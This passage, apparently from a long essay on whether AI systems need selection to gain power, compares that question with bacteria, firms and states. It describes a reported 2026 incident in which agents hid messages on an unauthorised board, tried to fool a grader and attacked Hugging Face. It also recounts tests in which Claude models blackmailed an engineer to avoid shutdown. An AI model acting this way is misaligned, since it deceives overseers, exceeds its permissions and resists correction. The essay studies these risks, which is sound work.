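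The lack of a malicious character is only partly reassuring. Yudelson and Ivanov say their result is almost no evidence against this route to misalignment in future models, and they suspect that limited ability was one reason the hacking didn't spread further. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face the following month apparently did so without malice, because their interest in scores carried over to computers outside the test.

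## The case that dangerous power needs little or no selection

Suppose a developer freezes a model, releases it, and replaces it a year later for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. Nothing selects among its rules after release, so premise 2 is true. The objection still fails if the model can gain power without such selection. It might do so by planning, or by acting on drives it picked up from human writing. A rare harmful version might take over in a few rounds of copying, or a common one might already run in so many copies that it doesn't need to spread.

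### Planning ahead

Natural selection finds useful behaviour by trial and error. If some advantage takes five steps, with 20 options at each step, there are 3.2 million possible sequences. When only the complete sequence gives any benefit, random trials need 3.2 million attempts on average to find it. A system that can predict whether a step leads towards its goal has to consider at most 100 options, and it can succeed on its first real attempt. People do this too. They planned the first Moon landing and succeeded, though none of their ancestors had been selected for landing there.

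Russell's coffee robot also finds its reason to disable the off switch by working out what would happen if it left the switch working. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler accepts that such arguments are correct when their conditions hold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made instrumental convergence widely known, applied it to systems that pursue final goals, which they seek for their own sake. Drexler complains that many writers drop this condition and apply the argument to anything intelligent. A model may be able to explain and even rank ways to take over a company without acting on any of them.

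Boudry adds that "goal" covers two different things. An animal's goals are drives that belong to a lasting self and stay with it in every situation, while an AI system's goals are narrow targets that depend on context. *Fetch the coffee*, a discussion on LessWrong, makes a related distinction between a robot with a hard-coded coffee routine and an agent with no such fixed routine. The robot may sometimes pour hot coffee on someone's ankle, but the agent is what worries people who study AI risk.

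Séb Krier, who works at Google, made the same complaint about the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, after it published a plan for managing advanced AI. He said the plan assumed that AI must be a single entity with its own drives. The group replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that he had mostly made assertions rather than arguments. In a passage that Boudry quotes, it also defended talk of AI motivations as useful and predictive. Boudry thinks this misses the question of whether any single system has goals coherent enough to make it one agent. But successful prediction is evidence on that question. If "it is trying to pass the test" correctly predicts what a system will do in new circumstances, the system has enough of a goal for Russell's argument to apply while the test lasts.

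A heuristic bundle can also contain a rule for planning. For example, a model might have learned to list the ways round an obstacle and try the most promising one. It would follow that rule out of habit, with no overall goal, and still benefit from foresight on each task. That foresight would normally end with the task, like the coffee robot's interest in survival, but tasks are getting longer. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months, which is more than tripling each year.

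### Drives from human writing

Language models are trained on text written by people whose ancestors competed for food and mates. The models learn to imitate the thinking of people who want to stay alive and who pursue power and resources, which Drexler calls the "mimicry channel". Natural selection may therefore have shaped an AI system's behaviour indirectly, even though the system never had to compete for food or mates itself. The same text also explains how to bargain, raise money and win allies, so a model can learn these skills as well as the drives.

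*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this could work. To predict the next line of a story, a model has to represent what the characters believe and want. It learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Traces of the others remain. In one test, researchers supplied the opening words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned a goal that it should keep secret. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that later training had encouraged that goal.

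In a more serious example, Claude 4 models placed in a fictional company during tests blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations: training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, the behaviour might have spread from another part of training, or safety training might have left a gap that was filled by expectations from the text the models first learned from. The paper mainly attributes the blackmail to the gap, because nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the test gave the model tools to act with. Reinforcement learning also made the misconduct rarer, which is hard to explain if reinforcement learning caused it.

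Drexler replies that such patterns are contingent agency, so they depend on context and developers can change them. Krier compares the model to a novelist, who doesn't reveal criminal intentions by inventing a villain. The blog post *Séb Krier needs to rethink* (2026) quotes his argument that a model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it would write romance in a romance novel.

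There is good evidence that context affects how a model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The blogger, who thinks Krier's account explains too little, gave Claude a fairy tale about a princess and asked for a similar story about "XP-708-DQ". The kingdom became a space station and the dragon became a rogue warship. The blogger argues that next-word prediction doesn't explain this change, just as layers of stone don't explain the design of a cathedral. The example also shows that a small cue can change a model's whole response, and developers can't foresee every cue.

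The evidence on retraining is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing temptations very similar to those in the tests. The average rate of misconduct over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, reduced misconduct as much and generalized better to unfamiliar situations. Training on documents about the character Anthropic wanted Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

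So developers can change these patterns, but they can also remove the most visible behavior without removing the rest. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

The comparison with a novelist also fails once a model has an email account, because the engineer receives the blackmail letter whatever it reveals about the model's goals. The better reason to doubt that imitation alone could make a system powerful is that the same character would have to reappear in one situation after another, and imitation seems to produce power-seeking only in some situations. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has any agency beyond the characters it simulates.

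### A rare variant that spreads

The robots with a broken stopping circuit, from a comment on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, illustrate how few rounds of selection an existing trait may need to become common. The commenter also described a kind of space settler that burns through shared resources. Such settlers might be very rare at first and never become more sophisticated, yet still come to dominate the frontier.

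The speed is easy to calculate. Let the odds of a variant be the number of agents that have it divided by the number that don't. If the variant leaves (1 + s) copies for every copy a rival leaves, its odds grow by that factor in each cycle:

odds after t cycles = starting odds × (1 + s)ᵗ

A variant that starts as one agent in a million has odds of 1 to 999,999. With an advantage of s, its odds multiply by 1 + s each cycle, so it takes ln(999,999) ÷ ln(1 + s) cycles to reach half the population, where the odds are 1 to 1. That is about 145 cycles (13.82 ÷ 0.0953) with a 10% advantage and about 20 cycles (13.82 ÷ 0.693) with a 100% advantage.

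| Advantage per cycle | Cycles to reach 1% | Cycles to reach 50% | Cycles to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 312 | 467 | 542 |
| 10% | 97 | 145 | 168 |
| 100% | 13 | 20 | 23 |

Luck can still eliminate a variant while it is rare. Yudkowsky gives the rule that a new gene's chance of taking over is about twice its advantage, so a gene with a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance. The rule is less accurate for large advantages. If each agent's number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, a single agent with a 10% advantage has about an 18% chance of founding a lasting line, and one with a 100% advantage has about an 80% chance. With ten agents that each have a 10% advantage, the chance that at least one founds a lasting line is 86%. If one in a million agents is such a variant, a population of 100 million contains 100 of them, and luck offers practically no protection.

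The best reply is that this is still selection, though only a little, so it needs copies that inherit the difference and an advantage that lasts. If people control the copying, they can take the advantage away, and they may have plenty of time to do it. At Lo and Zhao's pace of three months to a year per cycle, a 145-cycle takeover would take 36 to 145 years, and the variant would be below 1% of the population for two thirds of that time. A 20-cycle takeover would take 5 to 20 years. But if agents copied themselves once a day, the 145-cycle takeover would take less than five months.

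Yudkowsky's post discusses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that any error ruins the copy. This would prevent new variants from arising, but it would also preserve the harmful trait in the descendants of any harmful variant that already existed.

### One model in many copies

A harmful rule doesn't need to spread if the developer installs it in every copy of a model on the day of release. Suppose a rule misfires in one task out of 100,000. A tester who tries 10,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing it misfire. If a million copies of the model then do 100 tasks a day each, the rule misfires about 1,000 times a day. No copy has gained an advantage over another, so selection plays no part.

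A thousand separate failures a day may do a lot of damage, but they don't amount to power unless the copies can pool what they gain. Drexler describes a legitimate form of pooling, shared updates he calls *fleet learning*, which would spread a bad lesson to every copy as quickly as a good one.

The strongest reply is that identical copies are also easier to correct. A developer who finds a fault in one copy of a model knows that the others have it and can retrain or withdraw them all together, whereas a breeder who finds a fault in one dog still has to check every other dog. The developer loses much of this advantage if the copies can coordinate before anyone notices the fault.

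### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents coordinated before anyone stopped them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software service. About 1,200 of them used this message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

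Many of the agents had exercises that were accidentally impossible to solve in the required way. They soon worked out how to calculate the right answers, but believed that a grader would read their records and reject answers they had got by cheating, so they set up large joint projects to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grading worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past one.

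The agents knew they were breaking the rules. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One declined to take part because it judged the attack malicious. But participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board, mostly within hours of the first serious breach. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. This fits the argument from scale well, because nearly every copy was already willing to join in.

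Nobody had selected these agents for survival, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information. One agent recruited for such an experiment still had a very large budget left, but it agreed because it thought the grader would disqualify it and its own chances were probably close to zero anyway. Another agent passed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and more time, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others. In animals, sacrifice for the group usually comes from a long history of selection among relatives, but these agents cooperated on a large scale without any such history.

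The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can work together to secure resources despite restrictions, without selection for persistence, but weaker evidence that they can keep those resources. Wijk and colleagues never saw the agents find a general way to fool the grader. Many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because of an outside process, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI later deactivated the research model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the safeguards in the company's public products would have detected the attack. A commentary on LessWrong, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught it, but warns against treating better detection as an improvement in the models' own behaviour.

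Some of the details may also be wrong. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and tended to favor the agents it was reading about. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

### Planning or trained habit

The incident seems to support the argument from foresight, though it may not prove it. The agents appeared to plan. They discussed their aims, divided the work among themselves, and in some cases weighed risks against benefits. One agent had thought of a way to send the others information about the grader after its own run ended. Shortly before it finished, it removed its own version because the risk of spoiling its result seemed greater than the likely benefit.

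But training could have produced much of the same behaviour by rewarding simpler rules. Wijk and colleagues report that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, the models probed their surroundings and communicated with each other more often as training went on. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, suspects the key to the incident is that it began while OpenAI was training a new model. If agents that looked for outside help when stuck had scored better, training would have strengthened that habit, and the agents could have followed it in July without working out where it would lead.

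The pattern of messages is consistent with such a habit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the incident an extended form of reward hacking and reports that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%. On those figures, a hard exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as one of the others. A rule triggered by being stuck would produce this result, but so would sensible planning, because an agent that can solve its exercise alone has little reason to ask for help.

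The agents' reasons for joining the attack don't settle the matter either. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned learning about the grader, which suggests a purpose. But agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. They also joined existing projects with little thought about their own exercises. Planning may be a habit that training rewarded, and the talk of "peers" and "sacrifice" may come from human writing. Purpose, trained habit and human writing could all have influenced the same agent.

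The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether such misconduct can be traced to particular rounds of reinforcement learning. Researchers could compare copies of a model saved before and after each round. They could also give agents exercises in which contacting others lowers their score, and tell them so. Agents acting from habit would tend to keep sending messages, whereas agents planning for a high score would stop. The difference matters to developers because retraining might remove a habit of contacting other agents, but a model that used the message board as part of a plan could look for another way to get the same help.

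## How much of the success of organisms, firms and states is due to selection

The objection's first premise is that heuristic bundles yield power mainly because selection removes the bundles that fail. But a company might instead succeed because someone designed it well, its managers learned from their mistakes, it copied a rival, or it was lucky. If one of these was the main reason, the company might have done nearly as well even if none of its failing competitors had closed. Bacteria, companies and states all provide evidence on this, and the importance of selection differs a good deal between them.

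### Bacteria in twelve flasks

The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*, all descended from one strain. Lenski describes the daily routine in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. Someone moves 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh liquid, which contains a limited supply of the sugar glucose as food. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, generations. Each population ends the day with roughly 500 million cells, and 5 million of them go into the next flask. Lenski planned to stop after 2,000 generations, but according to *Simulating the host niche*, the bacteria have now passed 80,000.

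The researchers also freeze samples every 500 generations. The bacteria revive when thawed, so the researchers can grow a strain in the same flask as its ancestor and count both before and after. The strain's relative fitness is the ratio of its growth rate to its ancestor's.

The daily transfer discards 99% of the cells at random, and hardly any die otherwise, so a mutant can become more common only by multiplying faster between transfers. Suppose it grows 10% faster than its ancestor. While the ancestor multiplies by 100, the mutant multiplies by 100 to the power 1.1, or about 158, so its numbers relative to the ancestor's rise by 58% a day. If it starts as one cell in 5 million and isn't lost by chance early on, it makes up half the population in about five weeks.

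Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment*, asked whether the improvement would ever stop. They compared two formulas that earlier researchers had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. In both, w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t ÷ (t + 4431)

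without a ceiling: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

| Generations | Fitness, formula with a ceiling | Fitness, formula without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The two formulas make nearly the same predictions for early generations, so the team ran more than 1,100 new contests with bacteria from nine of the populations to compare later ones. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The formula with a ceiling had predicted a rise of 1.3%, and the formula without one had predicted 3.9%. Selection was still raising fitness after decades in an unchanging environment, though far more slowly than at the start.

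These figures measure success against a rival. *The stagnation paradox* says they should not be read as growth rates for bacteria living alone, and reports that evolved populations grown on their own yield fewer but larger cells than the ancestor did. For the question of power, success against a rival is the more relevant measure, because the winner takes glucose that the loser would have eaten.

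The most striking change involved citrate, a chemical included in the liquid to help the cells take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't eat citrate when oxygen is present. After 15 years, cells in one of the 12 populations evolved the ability, and their descendants came to dominate that population. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes some of the steps. One set of mutations produced a rudimentary ability and later ones refined it, which is a small example of cumulative selection. The other 11 populations had the same ancestor, food and daily cull, but none of them had evolved the ability even after 75,000 generations.

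Selection also didn't promptly remove the cells that couldn't eat citrate. A minority of them lived alongside the new type for over 10,000 generations and then died out. To find out why, Lenski's team restarted 20 populations from each of two earlier points, and the minority didn't die out in any of them. Lenski suspects that the extinction was due to a change in the water or some other accident, such as soap left in a flask.

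Even so, selection explains practically all of the bacteria's gains. Nobody designed the improvements, and the cells couldn't learn from one another or pick up genes from other species. A single round of selection would have achieved nothing, because the founding cells were virtually identical. The gains required new mutations, faithful copying and thousands of rounds of selection.

Premise 1 therefore holds for these bacteria, except that it describes selection as the removal of failures. The experiment removed cells at random, and the better strains won by outgrowing the others. Wild bacteria can also acquire useful genes from other species, as the few natural strains of *E. coli* that eat citrate in the presence of oxygen apparently did. Such borrowing can make a strain successful without a long history of failures of its own, although selection presumably produced those genes elsewhere.

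### Markets that keep the profitable

Economists have argued for more than 70 years about whether markets select firms in much the way that natural selection acts on organisms. Alchian (1950) started the modern debate with *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Textbooks assumed that firms maximise profit, but a firm facing an uncertain future can't know which action will do that. One investment may have a higher average return and another a smaller risk of loss, and the goal of maximising profit doesn't settle which the owner should choose. Alchian proposed that economists could do without the assumption, because profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whether the survivors reasoned well or were lucky.

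He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, even though no driver planned anything. The observer may think those drivers wise, and different drivers will seem wise if the petrol moves to another road.

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that the firm hasn't changed the size of its workforce. The firms that already used more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive. The average firm becomes less dependent on labour even though no firm has changed. In the Price equation, the selection term accounts for all of this change.

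Alchian also took luck more seriously than most later economists have. He used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss no longer leads. The chance that a pair is still playing after N tosses is about √(2 ÷ πN), which leaves roughly 80 of the million pairs after ten years and 8 after a thousand. (Alchian's own figures are slightly higher.) A firm may likewise have lasted a century by luck alone.

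Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns, even if habit or chance actually guides them. He compared them to the leaves of a tree, which grow densest where the sun is, as if each had calculated how to get the most light, and to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry. His reason was that firms whose behaviour happens to be consistent with maximising returns will prosper and expand, while the rest will lose money until they close.

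Friedman's argument requires much more of selection than Alchian's does. Alchian's survivors only have to beat their actual rivals, as in a race, which someone wins even if nobody runs hard. Friedman's have to come close to the best possible behaviour. Selection for survival can also favour different behaviour from selection for growth. Suppose that a bold firm has a 90% chance each year of growing by a third and a 10% chance of ruin, an average gain of 20%, while a cautious firm always grows by 5%. Out of 1,000 firms of each kind, all the cautious ones survive for twenty years but only about 122 of the bold ones do. Those 122 firms, however, own more than 90% of all the capital. Whether the market seems to reward caution or boldness therefore depends on whether one counts firms or capital.

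### What a firm would have to inherit

Edith Penrose attacked the whole comparison with biology in 1952. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she held that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ crucially from organisms because people run them deliberately. Animals compete because they produce more young than the food supply can support. Firms don't breed, so they compete only because their owners want profits. The theory that compared firms to organisms therefore relied on the profit motive, though it claimed to do without motives.

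Penrose also disliked the politics of the analogy, which she thought made the growth of big business look natural and inevitable. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who compared a large business to a prize rose that a gardener can grow only by sacrificing the early buds around it. Her complaint about how people have used the idea is fair, but it isn't evidence against the idea. Her point about motives is much stronger, though it doesn't show that selection among firms is unimportant, because purposeful people can still fail. Late in life, she herself praised evolutionary work in economics.

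Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his 1964 dissertation by building simple models of an evolving industry. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Winter's critique as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection would favour firms that maximise.

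Market selection can change how an industry behaves only if firms' future actions resemble their past ones. Imagine 1,000 shops that each choose between two prices every year, where the wrong price ruins a shop. If each shop chooses by tossing a coin, about half close each year, and the survivors are no better at pricing than those that closed. If instead half the shops always choose one price and half always choose the other, the 500 with the wrong price close in the first year, and the rest keep choosing the right one. But if the right price later changes, all the remaining fixed-rule shops fail at once, whereas about half of the remaining coin-tossing shops survive that year.

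Real firms fall somewhere between these extremes. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) identifies *routines* as what firms inherit. A routine is a group's disposition to respond to certain cues in a certain way. A factory's routines persist over the weekend, when nobody performs them, and can outlast any single employee if the replacement learns the job. Routines therefore closely resemble heuristics. Routines spread to other firms when staff change jobs, consultants pass on what they have seen elsewhere, or a law or trade association requires them.

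Firms copy routines much less faithfully than organisms copy genes. An imitator can see what another firm does, but not the habits and tacit knowledge behind it, so it has to rebuild them. Hodgson and Knudsen think routines last long enough and are copied well enough to count as replicators, though they say whether the copying is good enough in a given case is an empirical question.

### A handful of bits

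In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky roughly estimates that people supply companies with designs that would take hundreds or thousands of bits to specify, and that selection through bankruptcy adds only "a handful" more.

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. An event that eliminates half the candidates supplies at most one bit about the survivors, and one that eliminates all but one firm in 1,000 supplies about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A business plan that settles 200 independent yes-or-no choices contains 200 bits. Selection could hardly find such a plan by bankrupting firms that chose at random, because even if every person on Earth started a firm, picking the best one would supply only about 33 bits. By the same measure, a mutation that spreads from one cell in 5 million to every cell in Lenski's flask represents about 22 bits of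 selection. Organisms copy their DNA so faithfully that such bits accumulate. Companies lose most of theirs, and Yudkowsky says that even with perfect copying they would be only about ten generations into their evolution.

This is convincing about where companies' complexity comes from, but less so about the source of their success, which is the subject of premise 1. Suppose skilled managers draw up equally elaborate plans for ten firms, and nine of the firms fail. The managers supplied nearly all of the bits, and the market supplied only log₂ 10, or about 3.3. But those 3.3 bits account for the entire difference between the firm that became powerful and the nine that didn't. A small amount of selection can matter a great deal when design has already produced good candidates and nobody can tell in advance which one is best.

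Readers of Yudkowsky's post suggested imitation as another alternative to bankruptcy in explaining the success of firms. One pointed out that a successful idea can spread from company to company without anything like reproduction. Another replied that this happens less than people think. Statistical methods of quality control, which W. Edwards Deming and others promoted to American manufacturers from the 1930s, had reached few companies even by the late 1980s.

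Imitation was already central to Alchian's account. He treated imitation, innovation and profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. He thought many business rules of thumb, such as adding a conventional mark-up to costs or following a rival's prices, were codified imitations of firms that had done well. Managers copy because they can't work out the best action, and because nobody blames them for doing what everyone else does. Some copy badly and by accident make an improvement, which others then copy.

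If imitators copy successful rules selectively, those rules become more common because they succeeded, which is selection in the broad sense. This doesn't require any firm to go out of business, since a failing firm can adopt a rival's rules and carry on. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible if "selection" includes selective copying than if it requires the market to remove failing firms.

### Traders without intelligence

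A 1993 experiment suggests that a group can also do well by following simple rules, without selection of either kind. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder set up an auction in which anyone could offer a price to buy or sell at any time, and filled it with computer programs that named prices at random. The programs had no memory and didn't learn or copy each other. In one version, their only restriction was that they couldn't trade at a loss.

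The researchers measured how much of the possible gain from trade each market achieved. If a buyer values an item at 10 and a seller can make it for 4, a deal between them creates a gain of 6 at any price they agree on. A market loses some of the possible gain when the wrong people trade. Suppose a second buyer values the item at 5 and a second seller can make it for 8. The best outcome is a single deal between the first buyer and the first seller, for a gain of 6. If the first seller deals with the second buyer instead, the gain is 1, and the remaining pair can add only 2.

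The restricted random traders achieved about 99% of the possible gain, roughly as much as human traders did in the same markets. Random traders who were allowed to make losses did considerably worse. The difference came from the ban on losses and from the rules of the auction, which give a buyer who values an item highly more chances to outbid the others. Elimination played no part, because no trader went bankrupt and left.

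This is a counterexample to the idea that only culling can make simple behaviour effective, but it applies only to the market as a whole. No individual random trader became rich or influential, and a trader with any skill could have exploited them. People also had to devise the auction rules, and traders may have arrived at them over the centuries by abandoning ones that worked badly. The experiment shows that good institutions can make up for members who behave simply, but it doesn't explain how good institutions arise.

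### Entry, exit and productivity

Many firms fail. US government figures show that about a fifth of new business establishments close within a year and about half within five years, though these figures overstate failure because some owners retire or sell rather than go bankrupt. Older businesses close less often, but this could happen even if the market didn't weed out bad ones. Borel's coin-tossers show the same pattern without any differences in skill, since a pair that has played for a long time usually has one player far ahead.

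A better test is to measure how much of an industry's improvement comes from replacing businesses and how much comes from businesses improving themselves. The calculation resembles the Price equation, with shares of output in place of numbers of offspring. Suppose an industry has two plants of equal size. Plant A's productivity rises from 100 to 110. Plant B, with a productivity of 80, closes, and a new plant with a productivity of 100 takes over its half of the market. Average productivity rises from 90 to 105. Plant A's improvement contributes 5 points of that gain (half of 10) and the replacement of plant B contributes 10 (half of 20), so two thirds of the gain comes from entry and exit.

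Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan made this kind of calculation with data on individual American workplaces. In manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, about half of the growth in productivity came from improvement within surviving plants, about a quarter from entry and exit, and the rest from shifts of output among surviving plants. In retail between 1987 and 1997, nearly all of the growth in output per worker came from entry and exit.

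The retail result is the best evidence for premise 1 in business, but many of the new shops belonged to national chains, and many of those that closed were independent. A chain opens a new branch by copying the format, stock system and training of its existing branches, so new branches inherit these unusually faithfully. It can also close a branch that does badly and keep the format. A successful chain therefore resembles Lenski's bacteria more than most companies do, because it grows by making near-copies of what works, although people designed the format and continue to adjust it.

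The manufacturing figures, by contrast, suggest a smaller role for selection, since half of the improvement happened within plants that stayed open. Even the quarter that came from plants opening and closing isn't all due to selection. New plants often do better because they have newer machines, which would have raised average productivity even if the plants that closed had been a random sample. On the other hand, the threat of closure may have made surviving plants improve more, and the calculation would count that as improvement within plants even though competition caused it.

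Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which they would not if markets removed inefficient firms quickly. In a 2011 survey of the research, Chad Syverson reported that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Research on China and India has found ratios of more than five to one.

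The same plants also tend to stay ahead or behind in productivity. Syverson reported that plants typically keep 60% to 80% of a productivity lead from one year to the next. At 80%, a third of the lead remains after five years. Without this persistence, the wide range in productivity could still be consistent with harsh selection if new inefficient firms kept replacing those that closed, much as harmful mutations keep arriving in a population. Some of the gap probably comes from inputs that statisticians fail to measure, such as the quality of managers, but many mediocre firms still survive for years.

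One reason is that markets don't select directly for efficiency. In 2008, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied American plants that made nearly uniform products, such as concrete, bread and ice, which let them measure physical output separately from price. They found that more efficient plants tended to charge less, and that efficiency helped plants survive but demand for their products mattered more.

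In a hypothetical example, one ice plant makes 120 blocks from each unit of input and sells them for $1.00 each. Another makes only 100 but sells them for $1.30 each because it is the only supplier in a remote town. The less efficient plant earns $130 from each unit of input and the more efficient one earns $120, so the more efficient plant is more likely to close if the market for ice worsens.

This is a problem for Friedman's defenders only if they equate profit with efficiency. It partly supports premise 1, which is about power, because a firm that can charge more than its rivals has more power, and market selection favours firms that are good at securing revenue, whether or not they are good at making things. But it also weakens the premise, because the remote plant owes its advantage to its location and not to any rule it follows, so another plant could copy all its routines and still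 fail.

### War and the survival of states

States seem to have an even harsher history of selection than firms. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and only about 25 in 1900. His explanation is that rulers needed money to win wars, and raising it required tax collectors, courts and censuses, which outlasted the wars. Rulers who couldn't raise enough money lost their lands to those who could.

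This is one of the best examples of power without an overall plan, since hardly any of the rulers meant to build a modern state. They were just trying to find money for the next war. But Tilly's account contains two causes. Conquest removed weak states, which is selection in the sense of premise 1. Preparing for war also strengthened the other states from within, which is not selection in that sense.

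Yudkowsky's measure can be used to estimate how much conquest alone could have contributed. The number of states fell from 500 to 25, so one in 20 survived, which amounts to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of selection in four centuries. War accounts for less than that, because some states disappeared through royal marriages and voluntary unions. A modern tax system involves far more than four yes-or-no decisions, so most of it must have come from officials who invented it, learned from experience or copied their neighbours. Still, 4.3 bits could have been enough to decide which of several kinds of state prevailed.

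In a 1994 book, Hendrik Spruyt examined how sovereign territorial states such as France came to prevail over their late medieval rivals, the city-states of Italy and the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading towns. War didn't quickly eliminate these rivals, which were rich and able to fight, and some lasted for centuries. Spruyt argues that sovereign states were better at standardising coinage, weights and measures, and at making their own subjects keep to agreements. Other rulers imitated them. States also preferred to make treaties with governments like themselves, which had clear borders and someone in charge, and this put the League at a disadvantage that had little to do with military strength.

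Tanisha Fazal's research on *state death*, in which a state loses control of its foreign policy to another, covers a later period. Of the 207 states she counted between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, about three quarters of them by force. Buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were especially likely to die because each rival feared that the other would take them first, so the victims weren't simply the states with the worst institutions. This danger depended on location, as the remote ice plant's high prices did, and a buffer state couldn't remove it by adopting its neighbours' habits.

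Conquest almost stopped eliminating states after 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against it that the United States supported. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded and now has 193, and many of the newcomers are too weak to have survived long in the Europe that Tilly describes. States kept improving even so, which one would not expect if elimination had been the main source of effective government. New states set up central banks, school systems and ministries on existing models, with very uneven results. The unevenness suggests that imitation has limits, since a government can copy an organisation chart in a week, but not the habits of the people who make it work. Hodgson and Knudsen describe the same difficulty for firms.

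States often copy others because they fear elimination, though, so the number of states eliminated understates the effect of war. Japan is the clearest case. After 1868 its leaders saw what Western powers were doing to the rest of Asia, and they rebuilt their navy on the British model and their army on the French and then the German. Japan became a great power within about forty years, without being conquered first and without a long series of failed Japanese states before it. But its leaders knew which armies to copy because those armies had beaten others.

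### How far the premise holds

Premise 1 combines a claim about where effective rules come from with a claim about why the powerful bundles we see are the ones that follow them. For Lenski's bacteria, selection among random mutations explains both, and the premise is very nearly true. For firms it is about half true. People design most of the rules and copy many of the others. Elimination then has a large effect on which firms remain, as American retail shows, but luck, location and loyal customers also matter, and badly run firms can last for years. The premise is weakest for states. Too few states have existed, and too few have died, for elimination to have built their institutions, and their survival has often depended on their neighbours. War influenced states at least as much by showing survivors what to imitate as by eliminating the losers.

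This weakens the objection more for some precedents than for others. Anyone who cites bacteria as a precedent still has to show that something comparable to natural selection acts on AI systems. Someone who cites Japan or a chain of shops has less to show, because those became powerful largely through rules that people designed or copied, and AI systems also get their rules from design, training and the imitation of people. But managers and rulers could see which of their rivals had prospered and which had failed, and they had strong reasons to care. A defender of the objection can still ask what would provide similar information and incentives in the case of AI.

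## What retraining, release decisions and customers select for

AI developers learn from test results, users' ratings and sales which of their models have done well, and they use that information to train the next version and decide what to release. This selection could build up power over time only if traits pass from version to version faithfully enough for small gains to accumulate, and if the people who test and buy AI systems favour traits that bring power.

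### What a new version inherits

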